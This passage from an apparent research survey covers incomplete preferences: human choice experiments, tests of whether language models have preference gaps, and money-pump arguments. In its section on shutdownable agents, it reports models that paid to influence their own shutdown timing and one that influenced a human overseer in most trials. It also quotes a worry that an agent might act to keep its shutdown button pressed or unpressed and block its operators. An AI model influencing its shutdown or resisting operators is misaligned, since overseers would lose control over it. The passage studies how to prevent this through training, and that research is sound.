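The first question compared the left bet with known chances of winning the same prize. The participant gave a lower and an upper limit, and the computer drew a chance at random. If the chance was above her upper limit, she received that chance of winning the prize. If it was below her lower limit, she received the bet. If it was between the limits, a coin toss decided which she received. She could avoid the toss by giving the same number for both limits. The second question used the same procedure for the right bet, and the third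 let her bet on one shape or choose any random mix of the two.

Suppose she gives limits of 45% and 55% for both bets. At the upper limit for each bet, she accepts a toss between that bet and a 55% chance when she could have had the 55% chance outright. If her preferences are complete and convex, a random mix of the two tosses must be at least as good as a 55% chance. Half the time, this mix gives her a bet on a random shape, which wins 50% of the time because one of the shapes is larger. Otherwise, it gives her the 55% chance. Overall she wins 52.5% of the time, so she would have to consider a 52.5% chance at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize.

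In general, if her upper limits are u(L) and u(R), complete and convex preferences require

½ × ( (u(L) + u(R))/2 + ½ ) ≥ the smaller of u(L) and u(R)

A narrower class covers the common models in which a cautious person considers several possible probabilities. It requires u(L) + u(R) ≤ 1.

The third question adds further constraints. Suppose a participant answers it by betting on the left shape outright, although her lower limit for that bet is 45%. At that limit, she accepts a coin toss between the left bet and a 45% chance of winning over the left bet alone. This toss wins 72.5% of the time if the left shape is larger and 22.5% if the right one is. Betting left with probability three quarters and right with probability one quarter would win 75% and 25% of the time, which is better in both cases. She should therefore prefer this mix to the left bet, but she turned the mix down in the third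 question.

Participants gave at least one range, instead of a single number, in 41% of rounds. In 90% of these rounds they broke the limits for the narrower class, and in 43% (about a sixth of all rounds) they broke the wider limits for all complete and convex preferences. 73% of participants broke the wider limits at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds. The 42% figure is stronger evidence because, as with the reversals, a single lapse is weak evidence.

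Most of these violations came from a mismatch between the ranges and the third answer. The ranges alone broke the wider limits in 18% of the rounds with a range, and in 8% among participants who had passed three easy checks. Someone who gave a range to show how unsure she was, without thinking about the coin toss it would lead to, could produce such a mismatch without having a gap. But the screen explained each answer's consequences as participants moved the sliders, and those who did well on a quiz about the rules broke the limits nearly as often as the rest.

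Comparing two pairs of shapes gives better evidence that participants distinguished ties from gaps. One pair consisted of squares, and the other of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Participants bet correctly about equally often on both pairs (58% for squares and 55% for rectangles). But they valued both bets at exactly 50%, as someone with a tie would, in half the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. With rectangles, they gave ranges more often (54% against 32%) and broke the wider limits more often (28% against 19%). Comparing rectangles means weighing height against width, so trade-offs may produce gaps even when the options are no harder to tell apart.

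Participants chose a random mix in the third question in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues divide these rounds among three sources of deliberate randomisation:

- **Indifference (32%).** The participant valued both bets at exactly 50%.
- **Hedging (38%).** Her answers didn't show indifference but were within the limits for complete and convex preferences.
- **Incompleteness (30%).** Her answers broke those limits.

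The second group may also include people with gaps, since they can still give answers within the limits. Halevy and colleagues therefore consider 30% a lower bound on incompleteness, but this holds only if few of the answers outside the limits were mistakes. Participants took slightly longer in the rounds where they answered outside the limits, with a median of 39.6 seconds against 34.6, so they weren't simply rushing.

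The limits also assume that participants treat each question separately. When an experiment pays for one randomly drawn question, participants can hedge across questions. Someone who bets on red in one question and black in another has a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. *Randomize at your own Risk*, by Baillon, Halevy and Li, found that about half of those who disliked unknown odds combined their choices in this way. Halevy and colleagues drew the question that would count before the rounds began, and report that their results also hold if participants combined their answers.

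### What each design takes for granted

Each design supports a conclusion about gaps only if a further assumption about the participants holds.

| Evidence of a gap | Assumption | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to a repeated question (Agranov and Ortoleva) | Nobody with complete preferences would vary her answers | Ties, hedging or changing rankings |
| "I don't know", with payment by estimated preferences (Nielsen and Rigotti) | People notice their own gaps and trust the estimate | Wanting a coin toss, or avoiding effort |
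| Reversals under forced choice (Nielsen and Rigotti) | Strict preferences are stable and people make few mistakes | Noise or changing rankings |
| Several coin tosses against an unknown urn (Cettolin and Riedl) | Certainty independence | Hedging, or a wider threshold for unknown odds |
| Unwillingness to pay for the toss (Cettolin and Riedl) | Anyone who values the toss will pay for it | A liking for the toss too weak to pay for |
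| Answers outside the limits (Halevy and colleagues) | Complete preferences would be convex, and people understand the ranges | Mistakes in matching one answer to another |

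## Tests on language models and trained agents

A language model doesn't get tired, so a researcher can ask it far more questions than a person would answer. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes an experiment designed with about 420,000 forced choices per model. With many models, a researcher can also read the probability that the model gives to each answer instead of repeating the question. One reading replaces the roughly 200 trials needed to tell a frequency of 60% from 50%.

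That reading holds only for one wording, one order and one set of labels, and changing any of these can change the answer. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning mostly determines the final letter, so the letter's probability is close to 0 or 1 and the researcher has to sample whole replies instead. At a temperature of zero, twenty identical answers may reflect a detail of the wording rather than a firm preference.

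The experiments on people used money to give participants a reason to report ties and missing preferences honestly. It also isn't clear what would give a language model such a reason, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. A model that answers "it depends" may have no preference, or it may have learned in training to avoid taking sides.

### Adding "equal" and "it depends"

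Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how extra answers change the results for 24 language models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each model. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should take priority, using five wordings and every pair in both orders. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another language model had identified the values behind each action, so every choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others.

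In the forced version, the model had to pick one side. The expanded version added two answers, one saying that the two sides were equal and the other that it depended or the model couldn't decide. Mahajan and colleagues call both of these added answers neutral. On the questions about stated values, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, Llama models still mostly picked an action, while some small Mistral models almost never did.

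The extra answers had opposite effects on the match between the two rankings, depending on where the researchers allowed them:

| Stated values | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

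The rise in the middle row makes sense if models settle some forced comparisons by position or wording. Those answers add noise to the stated ranking, and a neutral option removes them. The fall in the last row is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues built the rankings only from dilemmas in which the model picked a side. A model that was neutral in 95% of the dilemmas would leave only 150 choices for ranking 16 values, so the correlation could fall from lack of data even if the model's preferences were stable.

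The main weakness for telling ties from gaps is that the analysis pools the two neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues chart how often each model gave each answer, but they drop both from the rankings. The expanded questions covered every pair of values, so the answers could be used to check whether two values marked "equal" compare the same way with every third value, as tied values should. Mahajan and colleagues don't report this check.

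An agent with complete preferences could also answer "depends." Someone might always put privacy first in medicine and truthfulness first in journalism. If asked which matters more in general, she could truthfully say that it depends, even though she has a ranking in every actual case. Each dilemma describes a specific situation, so "depends" is better evidence of a missing preference there. But a model that tends not to take sides on moral questions would give the same answer.

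### How reliable is "can't decide"?

Researchers can check whether models use such answers properly by asking questions with a known correct answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a set of preferences and asked what followed from them. The information settled only some of the questions.

Knowing only that a traveller ranks a boat trip above a massage and a massage above a dinner doesn't tell us whether she would rather have the boat trip alone or the massage and the dinner together. On almost every question of this kind, all four models compared the packages by their best item, which here would mean choosing the boat trip. They did so even when this meant choosing a single item over a package of 20. They rarely mentioned that this rule was an assumption.

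The models made different mistakes when they had to work out whether a chain of comparisons linked two items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when there was no chain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B often stopped searching too early and called two items incomparable when a chain did link them. Adding the option "not enough information" helped Gemini recognise real gaps, but it led Claude to choose it even when the question had an answer.

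These questions show that a model may fail to report a gap described in its prompt, and that offering a way to report gaps can produce false reports. An experimenter who asks a model about its own preferences should therefore include some pairs for which the right answer is known. Because the questions here concern someone else's preferences, they can't show whether the models have gaps of their own.

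Two other studies looked at what happens to a model's remaining choices once it is allowed to decline. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, and varied the source of each fact. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer, which cancels out any preference the model had for one answer before it saw the sources. In general, models favored facts from governments most, then newspapers, then individuals.

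Schuster and colleagues then added the answer "Can't be answered", labelled the answers with numbers instead of letters, and presented them in every order. The models had no good factual basis for choosing between the other answers, but most still picked one of them in more than half of cases. OLMo-2 7B gave the new answer a probability of only 0.2%. All 13 models still ranked the sources transitively, and 11 produced the same ranking as before. This is good evidence that the forced choice hadn't created the preferences between sources.

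Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, added "Prefer not to answer" as an option in tests of social bias. A typical question was whether a school should hire Mary or James as a mathematics teacher, with no other information given. They measured bias as the difference between the shares of definite answers favouring each side, so zero means an even split. They describe the effect of the extra option as marginal.

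That description fits some of the tests better than others. On StereoSet, which contrasts stereotypical sentences with their opposites, the ten main models declined less than 20% of the time and their bias changed by less than six percentage points. On a test that offers an advantage to one of several demographic groups, Llama 3.1 70B declined 92% of the time, and its bias fell from 77% to 33%.

When forced to choose in this second case, Llama showed a bias of 77%, which means it chose the favoured side about 89% of the time. So its neutral answers mostly replaced choices that had been quite predictable. This looks more like a habit of refusing to compare demographic groups than like missing preferences, though a missing preference that the model always settled the same way when forced to choose would give the same figures.

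Models' claims to be choosing at random are no more reliable. Marcuzzi and colleagues took cases where a model made this claim, swapped the order of the options, and checked whether it picked the same side again. Random choices would match half the time, but on StereoSet the models' choices matched between 59% and 82% of the time. When the prompt told them to answer at random, GPT-OSS 120B came close to an even split, but Llama 3.1 70B still had a bias of 59%.

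Reasoning can also turn an even split into a strong preference. On StereoSet, GPT-OSS 120B showed no bias when it had to answer at once and a bias of 65% when it reasoned first. The model may have had a preference that it needed time to work out, or it may have had none until the reasoning produced one. Either way, a result about gaps applies only to the mode tested, with or without reasoning.

### Ladders of improvements

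Ajayi and colleagues came closer to a small-improvement test. They took statements from the list of outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, and wrote three worse and three better variations of each, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. They varied one property at a time, such as the quality of an object, and avoided simply increasing the quantity. To check that the steps were in a sensible order, they had GPT-5.5 compare and rank them, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

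They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects. This is like comparing seven versions of the seaside week, from bad to excellent, with the same mountain week. They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero. The win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's statement, and the seven win rates against one fixed statement form a curve. With 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements, each model produces 3,000 curves.

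Ajayi and colleagues count a curve as coherent if it never falls as the steps improve. The table gives the results for some of their models. The last column shows how often a standard test found a significant trend in the curve.

| Model | Chose the better step within a ladder | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
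| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Models almost always preferred the better of two steps on the same ladder. But across all 16 configurations, only 59.5% of curves never fell. In the rest, a model chose an improved statement less often than the original against the same alternative. Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell for every version of GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models' values are.

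Ties can't explain the falling curves, because if one step is tied with the fixed statement, every worse step should lose and every better one should win. A gap can make the curve fall, but whether it does depends on how the model settles the choice. Suppose a model has no ranking between any of the seven steps and the fixed statement:

| What settles the choice | Win rates | Chance that the curve never falls |
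|---|---|---|
| A new coin toss on every trial | Scattered around 0.5 | Less than 1 in 500 |
| A detail of the wording, in the same way on every trial | 0 or 1, at random from step to step | 1 in 16 |
| The position of the options | Exactly 0.5 | Certain |
| A fixed rule about the subject | All 0 or all 1 | Certain |

So this test can give an agent with the same transitive preferences almost any score. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were near 0 or 1, and take this to mean that the models commit firmly to inconsistent choices. But at a temperature of zero, a model with no preference would also produce such win rates if the wording settled each choice. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning would help distinguish these explanations. If wording settles the choices, the falls should move to different steps, while a real cycle in the preferences should stay where it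 was.

A curve that stays flat passes the test, but it can mean several things. If it stays near 0 or 1, the model probably prefers one subject to the other by a wide margin. For example, six improvements to a generator would not outweigh a global recession. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have many curves of this kind. When it reasoned, 80% of its curves never fell but only 58% had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without a significant trend.

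A flat curve at one half would be more interesting, because six noticeable improvements together would not have settled the choice, and a single threshold can't explain that. The researcher would still have to look at the two orders separately to rule out a position habit, and improve the fixed statement as well to rule out a very noisy score for it. Even then, a changing ranking would remain possible.

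Ajayi and colleagues also found that curves fell more often on some subjects than on others. When models answered without reasoning, 38% of curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion never fell, compared with 68% of those about life and species. The researchers suggest that this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training data. We might also expect gaps or several competing rankings on contested subjects. But these figures come from three ladders on personal freedom, only one on religion, and four on life and species.

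The results limit how wide any gaps could be. A model of the choices that included the step predicted held-out answers much better than one with the steps shuffled, and the difference was significant for about 95% of ladders. So improvements usually affect choices between subjects, and most gaps, if any exist, are narrower than a whole ladder or involve only some of the fixed statements.

### Agents trained to choose at random

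In these experiments, researchers looked for existing gaps, but Thornley's shutdown proposal requires them to create gaps between every long and every short course of events. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to choose this way in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

Each agent moved around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, an episode ended after four moves unless the agent entered a certain cell, which added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. An agent trained in the usual way learned to extend the episode almost every time.

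To make the agent vary its choice, Thornley and colleagues played many episodes in a row in the same grid and reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin of value c was

λ^(n − E/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant below 1, E is the number of episodes so far, n is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long episode three times and the short one once. The multiplier for another long episode is 0.9, and for a short one it is about 1.11. The agent can't tell how many episodes have gone before, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose each length half the time.

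The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes the best long episode and the best short one equally rewarding, even though the coins differ in value. At either length, the agent still earns more by collecting the better coin.

Thornley and colleagues measured success with two scores. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length:

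Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a certain choice scores 0. The trained agents came close to 1 on both measures.

These agents learned a separate policy for each grid, so they couldn't apply it to a new one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen. Networks trained on many grids with two standard training methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. They collected more of the available coins in the new grids than networks trained in the usual way.

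They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt offered four options, a better and a worse one at each of two lengths. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a probability of 99.5%. After training, both models divided their choices almost evenly between the two lengths and nearly always picked the better option of the length they chose. Their neutrality on new prompts rose to 0.998 and 0.999.

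The entropy score changes little until the split is quite uneven, so a split of 70 to 30 still scores 0.88. Llama scored 0.71 before any training, when it gave the long options an average probability of 79%. That isn't far below the 0.75 and 0.77 of the networks trained on grids, although the tasks were different.

A more serious limit is that a perfect score doesn't distinguish a gap from a tie. Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as random choice, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats neutral agents as having no preference for longer histories. But an agent could also split its choices evenly between two tied options. By Thornley's definition, it has a gap only if some improvement or worsening of one option doesn't lead it to choose reliably between them.

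The training prompts already contain the options this test needs: a worse and a better long option, A and A+, and a worse and a better short option, B and B+. When offered all four, the trained models choose A+ half the time and B+ half the time. Either a tie between A+ and B+ or a missing preference between long and short options would explain this. Offering only A and B+ would distinguish the two explanations. If A+ and B+ are tied, the model must choose B+ over A every time, because it always chooses A+ over A. If the preference is missing, the model should still split evenly.

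In a similar test in the original experiments, Thornley and colleagues removed the divisor m, varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other, and trained a new agent for each value. When the coin in the long episode was worth ten times as much, the agents leaned towards long episodes, but neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means they still chose the less likely length more than about 11% of the time. Because each value had a new agent, the results show how the reward affects what an agent learns, not how a trained agent responds when one of its options improves.

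Cullen and colleagues provide better evidence with prompts in which the model could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Paying made a long episode more likely and raised the expected score overall, but lowered the expected score for each length taken separately. An agent that ranked everything by score would pay. An agent with gaps between lengths, and with the attitude to risk that Thornley's proposal requires, would not. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the average probability of paying:

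| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 |

More random behaviour would have moved both models towards 0.5, so it can't explain these results. It could explain the result of an earlier version of the experiment with a smaller Llama model, where training reduced the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

Cullen and colleagues also varied how influencing shutdown affected the score for each length. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when it raised those scores, was close to evenly split when it left them unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered them. This is roughly what we would expect from a gap. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised the scores. It seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown, which is itself a preference.

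### A combined test

No experiment above separates all the explanations, but most of the necessary parts exist. A researcher could combine them as follows:

1. **Build two ladders.** Use the seaside weeks A and A+ and the mountain weeks B and B+, described in enough detail that the answer doesn't depend on missing facts. Check that the model takes A+ over A and B+ over B at least 99% of the time, in both orders.
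2. **Force a choice on all six pairs.** Vary the order, labels and wording, and analyse each order separately before averaging. With probabilities, 20 wordings in both orders need 240 prompts. If the model reasons first, the sample sizes worked out for the four-option test come to about 980 replies, spread over many wordings.
3. **Repeat the pairs with separate free answers.** Let the model answer that the options are equally good, that it has no ranking of them, that it needs more information, or that it would rather not answer. Include two identical holidays, where it should answer "equally good", and a holiday with no description, where it should ask for more information.
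4. **Test for a mixture of rankings.** Repeat the earlier test with three extras, offering each one (a boat trip, a massage or a dinner) against the package of the other two. If the model always prefers a larger package to a smaller one that it contains, a total frequency above 1 for the single extras rules out a mixture.
5. **Run the same test on agents with known preferences.** The models that Cullen and colleagues trained could serve as examples of a gap, once the comparison of A with B+ confirms it. A model told to follow Tversky's threshold rule would provide a known cycle.

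The main explanations then predict different results. In the table, "gap" means a gap between every seaside week and every mountain week, and between each extra and the package of the other two.

| Explanation | A over B | A+ over B | A over B+ | Free answers | Total for single extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie between A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | "Equally good" for A and B; names the improved week in the other pairs | At most 1 |
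| Gap, settled by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | "No ranking" for all three pairs | 1.5 |
| Gap, always settled for the seaside | 1 | 1 | 1 | "No ranking" for all three pairs | Depends on the rule for extras |
| Alternating between seaside first and mountains first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Names a week, but not always the same kind | At most 1 |
| Cycle of A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Always names a week | Can exceed 1 |
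| Prefers the seaside but has a habit of declining | 1 | 1 | 1 | Declines, perhaps even between A+ and A | At most 1 |

The hardest case is a model that always chooses the seaside when forced to choose and declines when it can. Its forced choices can't show whether it prefers the seaside or has a gap between the two options and follows a fixed rule. If it also declines to choose between A+ and A, it probably has a habit of declining. If it declines only between the seaside and the mountains, both explanations remain possible. Changing the instructions might help. If the model has a gap, suggesting a different tie-breaking rule should easily switch it to the mountains. If it prefers the seaside, it should abandon the suggested rule as soon as it may choose freely.

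## The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

Detecting a gap in an agent's preferences doesn't show that the gap is a mistake. To show that it is one, philosophers usually argue that gaps could make the agent lose something it values. They mainly use the money pump, a series of trades, known in advance, that leaves the agent with something it ranks below what it could have kept. Money pumps provide a strong argument against cycles, but the argument against gaps requires several further assumptions.

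### A cycle that costs money

The holidaymaker who ignores price differences of $100 or less prefers A+ (the seaside week with the boat trip) to A (the plain seaside week), A to B (the mountain week), and B to A+. Suppose she has booked A+, and a travel agent charges $1 for each change of booking. She pays $1 to change to B, another $1 to change to A, and a third to change back to A+. She now has her original booking and $3 less, and the agent can repeat the three changes.

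Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a professor in the same position, who pays his dean $20 for each of three contract changes and ends up with his original contract. The argument assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay at least a tiny amount to get the preferred option.

Someone who looks ahead can escape this simple pump. Suppose there will be at most three offers, and they stop if she refuses one. She knows that if she trades B for A, she will then pay to change A for A+, and will end up with A+ after paying three fees. She would rather have B after paying one fee, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid $1 for a holiday she prefers to A+, which is not a loss.

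Gustafsson therefore puts the payment at the start. The holidaymaker again holds A+, and the travel agent makes up to three offers, stopping if the holidaymaker accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep A+.
2. Exchange A+ for A.
3. Exchange A+ for B.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take B. At the second offer she is therefore effectively choosing between A and B, and she would take A. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A+ for $1 and ending up with A, so she pays the dollar. Yet she could have kept A+ for free by refusing all three offers. With her threshold, the travel agent could charge her up to $10.

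She has a strict preference at every step, so her preferences lead her to the loss. Paying makes sense given what she expects to do later, so Gustafsson criticises the cycle that creates this expectation rather than her decision to pay. The design also avoids a common objection to backward reasoning, because she never has to assume that she would stay rational after making an irrational choice.

### A loss that the agent can avoid

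Now take an agent that prefers A+ to A but has no ranking between B and either seaside week. It holds A+ and faces this decision tree:

- **First choice:** keep A+, or give it up and go on.
- **Second choice, if it went on:** take B or take A.

The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may pass up A+. It doesn't prefer B to A, so it may then take A. Both steps are consistent with its preferences, but together they leave it with the plain seaside week when it could have kept the one with the boat trip. If it tosses a coin at each choice, this happens a quarter of the time.

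An agent for which A and B are tied never makes this mistake. It prefers A+ to B as well as to A, so it keeps A+.

The cyclic agent can avoid its loss only by acting against one of its strict preferences. The agent with the gap can avoid its loss without violating any of its preferences, either by keeping A+ or by going on and taking B. Gustafsson calls this second kind of pump non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit an agent, since the exploiter may end up only trading B for A+.

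### How Gustafsson turns it into a forced loss

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that the possible loss shows something about rationality. Applied to an agent that gives up A+ and then takes A, his argument runs as follows:

1. It is irrational to end up with A when the agent knew the decision tree and could have kept A+.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices was irrational.
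3. Taking A instead of B was not irrational, because A+ was no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A.
4. So giving up A+ was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. Giving up A+ is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to take B.

The resulting rule of caution is that the agent shouldn't give up an option if the next choice might leave it with a worse version of the same option, unless it prefers the other possible result to the option it gave up. An agent that follows this rule keeps A+ in the small tree and loses nothing.

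But caution makes the agent vulnerable to a longer pump. The holidaymaker who won't trade off rest against adventure is a suitable target, because she doesn't rank any seaside week against any mountain week. She has booked A++, the seaside week with two extras, and the travel agent offers to exchange it for A+, then A, then B+, then B. As before, the offers end once she accepts one.

- **If B is offered,** she might keep A++ or take B, since she doesn't rank them.
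- **If B+ is offered,** refusing it could therefore leave her with B, which is worse, or with A++, which she doesn't prefer to B+. Caution tells her to take B+.
- **If A is offered,** she is really choosing between A and B+, and might take either.
- **When A+ is offered,** refusing it could therefore leave her with A, which is worse, or with B+, which she doesn't prefer. Caution tells her to take A+.

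She gives up one of her two extras, although she could have kept both by refusing every offer. Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump. Here, unlike in the small tree, any agent that follows the rule of caution must take the loss.

The money pump works only if the worsenings are small enough to fit inside the gap. Take the agent described earlier with two utility functions, one counting rest double and the other counting adventure double. Both functions rank A++ above B, so this agent would refuse B at the end. It could then safely refuse everything except perhaps B+, and it would turn down A+ at the start. The travel agent would need smaller extras to exploit it.

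Gustafsson also considers a tree in which caution can't help. The agent first chooses between two menus, one with A and B+ and the other with A+ and B. From either menu, it may take a holiday that had a better version on the other menu. Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation, because the seller may only have exchanged one holiday for another. He sets the standard this high because, if forgoing a sure gain were enough to show irrationality, simply preferring more money to less would be irrational. An agent with that preference could face an endless series of offers, each adding money to what it already has, with a penalty for never stopping. Whenever it stopped, it could have gained more by stopping later.

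### The premises

The argument needs several premises beyond the five steps above:

- **A gap survives some small worsening of an option.** Gustafsson treats this as part of the definition. If we took someone with an ordinary complete ranking and relabelled every tie as a gap, nobody could exploit her more easily than before, so the label has to make some difference to choices.
- **The survival is symmetrical.** If the agent still has no ranking after a slight worsening of one option, the same must hold for some slight worsening of the other.
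- **The agent reasons backwards,** at least about choices it can reach without doing anything irrational.
- **Only what the agent can still get matters.** The rationality of a choice doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that are no longer within reach. Step 3 relies on this.
- **The pump could happen, and once is enough.** If preferences would force an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however rarely a pump occurs in practice.

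The symmetry premise seems harmless for an agent with a few utility functions that disagree about two options, because the functions will still disagree if either option is made worse by a small enough amount.

The rule of caution is harder to accept for an agent that knows how it will settle the later choice. Suppose the holidaymaker always chooses the mountains when she has no ranking, and knows that she does. For her, giving up A+ in the small tree amounts to choosing B, which she is free to do. Gustafsson replies that his five steps include nothing about what she expects, so they apply to her as well. But applying them to her makes the first step more doubtful. If she expected to take B and then took A, she knew what choices were coming but was wrong about what she would do, which looks like a bad prediction rather than a willingness to accept a loss.

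### A rule against taking something worse

Thornley rejects the premise that an agent should consider only the options still available to it. He proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. In the small tree, the agent may turn down A+, but if it does, it must then take B.

He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it reasons backwards. Suppose the agent turns down X to choose between Y and Z. It would do so only if at least one of them was not worse than X. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if the rule excluded Y for being worse than X, while the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent wouldn't have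 turned down X.

In the longer pump, the rule alone doesn't stop the holidaymaker from taking A+ at the start, since she hasn't yet turned down A++. She also has to foresee how she will apply the rule later. It forbids taking A after refusing A+, and taking B after refusing B+, so refusing A+ can lead only to B+ or A++. She prefers A++ to A+, and B+ is not worse than A+, so she has a good reason to refuse A+ and no reason to accept it.

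Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, which is to stick to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he objects that the policy is backward-looking. Suppose the holidaymaker has refused B+ and now has to choose between A++ and B. Her only reason for not planning to finish with B was that she could finish with B+ instead, and that reason no longer applies. In his view, using a lost opportunity to choose between two holidays that she can't rank is like using a sunk cost.

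Sunk costs usually do harm by leading people to reject something better. The rule can't lead an agent with transitive preferences to do this, because it only settles choices that those preferences leave open. Gustafsson can reply that if the agent may also rationally break the rule, it may still rationally incur the loss, and his five steps apply again. The two philosophers are partly answering different questions, since Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and Thornley asks what capable artificial agents will do. An agent that reliably follows the rule avoids the loss whether or not breaking the rule would be irrational.

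The economist Michael Mandler defends a rule that doesn't require the agent to remember what it has turned down. In the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences* (2025), he suggests that an agent can protect itself by refusing to exchange what it has for any option it can't rank against its current one. The holidaymaker with A++ then refuses all four offers. This rule can also explain why people tend to keep what they have. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, contrasts this explanation with the usual one in behavioural economics, in which people's preferences change with what they own. If preferences change in this way, he argues, we can't judge whether a decision makes someone better off. If preferences are fixed but incomplete, keeping the status quo serves people's interests, and we have no reason to expect them to stop doing so over time.

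If every offer has the form "exchange whatever you have for X", as *Why Not Subagents?* also assumes, an agent following Mandler's rule never ends up with something worse than an option it passed up. It accepts only what it prefers to its current holding, so its holding never gets worse. Suppose it refused some X that it prefers to its final holding. Its final holding is at least as good as what it had when it refused X, so by transitivity it preferred X then too and would have accepted it. The guarantee fails when one offer depends on the answer to another. If the agent holds A and can get A+ only by first accepting B, which it does not prefer to A, it refuses B and misses an improvement, unless it looks ahead.

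### Does the rule hide the gap?

Critics have also objected that an agent following such a rule will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. This matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from caring when it is shut down. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post with Petersen's theorems about a related rule, a reader describes how the agent, once switched on, might somehow settle on either making sure that its shutdown button is pressed or making sure that it isn't. It would then act as though it preferred that outcome and would stop its operators from changing it.

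The objection is partly right. Once an agent has given up A+ for B, the rule makes it refuse A, just as it would if it preferred B to A. Anyone who saw only those two decisions could explain them with a complete ranking.

But the rule doesn't always hide a gap. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, starts with A, and makes the following exchanges for free: A for B, B for A, A for A+, and A+ for B. It never takes anything worse than an option it has turned down, so it follows Thornley's rule throughout. Yet no complete and transitive ranking allows these exchanges. The first two would mean that A and B are tied, and the last that B is at least as good as A+. Since A+ is better than A, B would have to be both tied with A and better than A.

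So the worry depends on the order of events. The rule lets the agent change direction as long as it hasn't turned down anything better than its current options. If its first decision commits it to a long plan, as in the shutdown case, it may have no later chance to change direction, and then the gap will make no visible difference.

### Arguments that already assume completeness

Some writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent will choose strategies worse for it than some available alternative unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and concluded that none of them shows this.

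The best-known representation theorem is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. By this theorem, expected utility can represent preferences over lotteries if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. So the theorem can't give an agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to fill them. It also doesn't address losses from trade. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

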